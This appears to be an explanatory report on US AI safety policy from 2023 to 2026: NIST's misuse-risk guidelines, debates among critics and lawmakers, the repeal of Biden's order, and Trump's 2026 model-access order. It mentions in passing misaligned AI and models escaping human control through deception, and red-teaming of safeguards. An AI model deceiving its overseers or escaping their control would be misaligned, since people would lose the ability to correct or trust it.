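The document that Kelly came on the show to discuss was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It has 21 recommended practices under seven objectives, all voluntary and mostly for the company that first develops a model. Briefly, the institute wanted developers to do the following:

1. Before training a model, work out who might misuse it and how, and estimate its abilities from those of similar models.
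2. Decide how much risk would be unacceptable, and plan how to stay below that level.
3. Protect the model from theft, and change or halt development if the protection isn't good enough.
4. Measure the model's dangerous abilities, and have red teams try to get past its safeguards.
5. Release the model only if the remaining risk is within the company's limit.
6. Watch for misuse after release, protect employees who report problems, and promise not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.
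7. Publish regular reports on tests and safeguards, and send verified cases of misuse to incident databases.

Some of the institute's advice is quite demanding. A company that wants to show its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon could start with cheap automated tests, but if the results were inconclusive or worrying, it would have to move to more expensive and realistic ones. It would also compare the model with other tools an attacker could already use, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. A failed attack by a weak red team would be weak evidence that the model is safe, so the institute wanted independent outsiders whose skill, time and resources matched a real attacker's, or who had extra help to make up the difference.

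The main weakness is that each company sets its own limit under the second objective. The institute allowed companies to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and to revise the limit as the expected benefits grew. Two companies could follow every recommendation, test very similar models and reach opposite decisions about whether to release them.

The institute also wanted reliable evidence that safeguards worked before a company depended on them, but it described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent". SIIA, a trade association for software companies, suggested labelling practices "aspirational" where there was no technical guidance on how to carry them out. The label would have been more accurate, but it would also have given companies an excuse to skip the hardest practices.

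The guidelines left out accidents, bias and false answers. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the draft but noted the need for guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The omission of misalignment is a little odd, because the executive order's definition of a dual-use model included the ability to escape human control through deception. NIST covered some of the other gaps in a separate guide to generative AI, which it finished the same day. It lists 12 risks, including false information and hate speech, and just over 200 actions for managing them.

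The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made another request in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), calling for a way to report misuse after a model's release. The draft already included a practice for this, but it let each developer define which events to report, so the reports would have been hard to compare.

The executive order might have given the guidelines some force. Buchanan told Haddad that the government would base its compulsory questions to companies on them, so a developer could ignore the advice but might still have to answer questions about the same subjects. In late July, however, Kelly told CSIS that the Commerce Department had not yet finalised its reporting rules. She also said that the administration had not missed any deadlines under the order. The White House stressed that the July releases, which included a first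 draft of the misuse guidelines, were on time, according to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024).

Kelly expected to finish the guidelines by the end of 2024. Instead, the institute published a second draft in January 2025, with changes based on comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The notice in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025) mentions new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, before the public comment period ended on 15 March.

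Trump's administration later returned to the idea of seeing powerful models early. On 2 June 2026, it issued an order on advanced AI and security, which CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay* discusses. On The CyberWire's *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026), Ben Yelin explained that the order would give officials an early look at new models so they could prepare for security risks. An earlier version had allowed 90 days for the review, and industry representatives objected.

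## Critics, lawmakers and reporters on the order and its repeal

Overly also interviewed many people who did not help carry out the Biden measures. The advocates and academics mostly wanted more protection than the White House offered, while two senators who worked on AI doubted that Congress should attempt a sweeping law.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, came on the show on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed the executive order. He had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on issues such as discrimination and privacy that the White House published in October 2022. According to POLITICO, he discussed how the order should build on the blueprint by giving federal agencies directions for buying and using AI.

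Without Congress, Biden had little power to make a private landlord explain why software had rejected a tenant, but he could set conditions for a federal agency that used software to decide who received a benefit. Because the government buys a lot of technology, such conditions also affect the companies that sell it.

The order did lead to rules of this kind. In March 2024 the White House budget office finished guidance that set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights and safety, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. But agencies may not follow such instructions. The think tank also reports that when the budget office told agencies in 2020 to list the laws under which they could regulate AI, they generally failed to comply, apart from the health department.

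Derrick Johnson, president of the civil rights organisation NAACP, argued on 26 October that Washington must force technology companies to put people before profits. The order could do little of that, because its only major requirement for AI developers was to report on security. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had discussed her bills on bias in AI on the show three weeks earlier. She had just reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of automated decisions in areas such as housing and jobs. POLITICO doubted that her bills would gain support, and that act did not pass.

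### Present harms and "doomsday"

Janet Haven, executive director of the research organisation Data & Society, argued on 8 December 2023 that policymakers should focus on AI's existing problems rather than what POLITICO called "doomsday scenarios about AI run amok". Two months later Overly interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible. Bengio had redirected his career and, in POLITICO's words, "wants to prevent AI from destroying humanity".

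Haven had the better evidence in 2023, because people could already show that software had treated them unfairly and nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped human control and caused a disaster. But waiting for that kind of evidence is dangerous if the first disaster could kill a great many people. Bengio only has to show that the chance of a catastrophe, even if small, is high enough to justify what it would take to prevent it.

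The two aims conflict more under some policies than others. A law that made companies let outsiders test their models would help with both discrimination and weapons. But an expert who spends a month checking whether a model can help make a virus does nothing for someone rejected by hiring software. Congress also has limited time, so its choice of priorities matters more than a large agency's would.

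Daniel Colson, whose AI Policy Institute polls Americans about AI, told Overly on 6 December that members of both parties feared AI's destructive potential and that this should push regulators to act. His polls are some evidence that non-specialists shared Bengio's concern. They are weaker evidence for any particular rule, because people can fear a technology without agreeing on what to do about it. In February 2024 Lee Rainie of Elon University discussed a report that found experts and the public disagreed about some of AI's biggest risks, and how that disagreement could make regulation harder.

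Some of what sounded like future harm in 2023 is now current. By June 2026 the Trump administration was worried enough about AI models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses that the president signed an order about it. That supports the case for preparing early, at least for cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether AI could escape human control.

### A sceptic who wanted strict rules

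Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is hard to place on either side. His episode of 9 April 2024 was titled "One critic's case for why artificial intelligence is actually dumb". At the time, he was also urging Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, to pass broad and strict legislation, and had written an article for POLITICO's magazine about what a big AI bill should contain.

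These views are compatible, because an unreliable system can do a great deal of damage if people trust it with decisions it can't make well. Marcus had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should review AI systems for safety before companies release them widely, much as it reviews medicines. Technology companies sometimes dismiss calls for regulation as science fiction, but Marcus wanted regulation even though he rejected many of their claims about how clever their products were. Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens his description of them as dumb but not his case for testing them.

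Charles Jennings, a former software executive, went further in August 2023, arguing that the most advanced AI was too powerful for private companies and that the government should take it over. POLITICO titled that episode "AI is the new atomic energy. Nationalize it."

### Lawmakers who wanted to do less

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, was one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. In the show's second daily episode, he argued that the answer to worries about bias, national security and even "doomsday scenarios" lay outside Congress. He correctly predicted that there would be no sweeping AI law. In May 2024, Young, Schumer and their two colleagues published a policy roadmap and left Senate committees to write the bills.

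Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had watched Congress repeatedly fail to pass technology laws, and on 28 September 2023 he advised it to try something less ambitious. Unlike Young, he still wanted Congress to do the work, but in smaller pieces.

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, offers some evidence for Warner's approach. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This narrow law addressed the harm that Arati Prabhakar had worried about most a year earlier, while broader bills did not pass.

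Small laws work best when a harm is familiar and easy to define. They are much harder to write for a model whose dangerous abilities nobody discovers until after its release. Because Congress was cautious, most of Biden's policy also depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel with a signature.

### Effective altruists and the funding of AI policy

POLITICO's reporters also appeared on the show, usually to discuss their own stories. On 20 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon talked with Overly about effective altruists who were spending millions of dollars to influence AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and some of its members think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways to do so.

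Bordelon's reporting centred on Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages much of the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) summarised his findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Young and the other two senators working with Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, each had a fellow in their office. A fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law on personnel exchanges allows non-profit groups to pay for such fellows.

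The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the institute started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Critics told POLITICO that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. They also feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

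The reporting shows that the foundation paid for access, but it is much weaker evidence that the fellows changed what lawmakers did. Young had a fellow and still opposed a sweeping AI law. Blumenthal, who also had one, proposed licences for AI companies, which would have restricted them much more than the voluntary commitments did. If the fellows were meant to protect the industry from regulation, his proposal suggests they did not succeed in his office.

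The dispute also reached the executive order through the research organisation RAND. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10.5 million to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, chose, and he spent some of it on technology policy training and research for policymakers on emerging technology. In 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked RAND about its part in drafting the order, which he linked to what he called the administration's "censorship agenda". The funding gave opponents another reason to distrust the order, though it does not by itself show that Open Philanthropy directed RAND's advice.

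Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that critical POLITICO stories had bothered the foundation, and that it had hired experienced political communications staff and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, told him that AI had "enormous potential to accelerate science" and could also pose unprecedented risks, which she called a common-sense view shared by leaders in both parties. Tani described the fellows as working in Democratic Senate offices, but Young and Rounds are Republicans.

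### Rivalry with Britain

POLITICO Tech's *In the battle for AI leadership*, dated 2 November 2023, featured Eugene Daniels, a co-author of POLITICO's Playbook newsletter, discussing "the political jockeying to be the world's AI leader". Britain was holding its AI safety summit that week. Biden had signed his order two days before the summit opened, and Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI in London on its first day.

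The timing let the United States arrive at the summit with its own policy instead of simply joining a British project. But White House officials had been working on the order for months, so it was not mainly a response to the summit.

### The repeal and what survived

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda, and gave no reason specific to AI. He gave his reasons three days later in a second order, which described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. A White House fact sheet called Biden's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. Trump also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and gave his advisers six months to produce new policies, according to Broadband Breakfast.

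The complaint about burdens was somewhat exaggerated. The reporting duty covered only very large models and computing clusters, and the Commerce Department never finished the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. But the order also gave agencies a long list of tasks, and companies could reasonably expect some of the resulting guidance to become the basis for stricter rules.

Overly covered the change that week with two guests who were broadly sympathetic to industry. On 22 January, Rob Atkinson, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, discussed what Trump's first orders meant for the industry and "why the industry should still have its guard up", according to ITIF's *A Big Pivot From 'Techlash' to Trump, Featuring Rob Atkinson* (2025). Five days later, Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, explained why he saw common ground with Trump on technology.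 POLITICO Tech's *Former Rep. Will Hurd on Trump's tech agenda* (2025) notes that Hurd had run against Trump and was now chief strategy officer at a defence technology firm. He had also sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

More of the work survived than the word "revoked" suggests:

- **Reports from developers.** These ended, since they depended on the order.
- **Agencies' own use of AI.** The budget office replaced its guidance in April 2025 but kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, and agencies kept their chief AI officers. Part of what Venkatasubramanian had wanted therefore outlasted the order.
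- **Technical guidance.** NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI remained available for companies to use.
- **Patents.** The patent office replaced Kathi Vidal's guidelines in November 2025, but an AI system still cannot be an inventor.
- **The AI Safety Institute.** It continued under a new name and kept working with companies on voluntary tests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. This was unfair to the institute, which had never had the power to regulate anyone. The renamed center would still test models for cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons risks, and would also assess foreign systems. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute that February.

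### Trump's AI plan and the states

Trump published his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. POLITICO Tech's *Trump's AI plan is a gift to Silicon Valley* (2025), released the next day, describes a plan to cut federal AI regulation and try to stop state regulation. The "catch" in the episode's title was Trump's campaign against "wokeness". Also on 23 July, he ordered agencies to buy language models only if their developers avoided building ideological bias into them. The order used the government's buying power, as Venkatasubramanian had proposed, but for a very different purpose.

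States had been regulating AI where Congress had not. In December 2023 the reporter Jeremy White told Overly that many AI bills were coming in California, and in September 2025 the state passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Companies complained that many different state laws would be expensive to follow. But the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

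Trump then tried to block state AI laws himself. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Overly discussed the plan with Bordelon and Gabby Miller on 11 December, the day Trump signed the order. POLITICO Tech's *Why Trump is fighting states over AI* (2025) predicted that the order would please Silicon Valley executives, anger some Republicans and start a legal fight with the states. POLITICO later corrected the episode because it had mischaracterised the position of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

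### Sharing models with the government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that returned to one of the Biden administration's main concerns. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a process for powerful models that could be used in cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

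| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company participation | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary |
| Models covered | At first, mainly those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those that pass a classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
| What the government gets | Information on training, security and red-team tests | Access to the model itself |
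| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's process is closer to the AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic than to Biden's reporting duty. It can give officials better information because they can test a model themselves instead of reading a company's results. But a company can refuse, and the NSA's threshold could miss a model whose main danger is that it helps someone make a biological weapon. Still, judging models by ability can catch a small but dangerous one, as Google's Kent Walker pointed out.

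Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called the order a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. According to PBS, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, saying that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. The order rules out using this process to create compulsory licences. It changes what the government wants to see much more than what it can make companies do.

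Officials still had ways to apply pressure. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by 24 June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was publicly urging Meta to join them. The administration said it had finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, but keeping the whole framework secret makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the reviews are any good.

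### New promises, and bills still waiting

Trump also turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). All but xAI had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. Duball described a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and concluded that the industry would continue to regulate itself.

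Like Biden's commitments, the accord at first had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

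An outside auditor could provide the kind of check that the Biden commitments lacked, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish. But the companies have set no date for the audits to finish, and a company that misses one of the new deadlines faces no penalty under the accord. Bills to regulate the most capable models were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.
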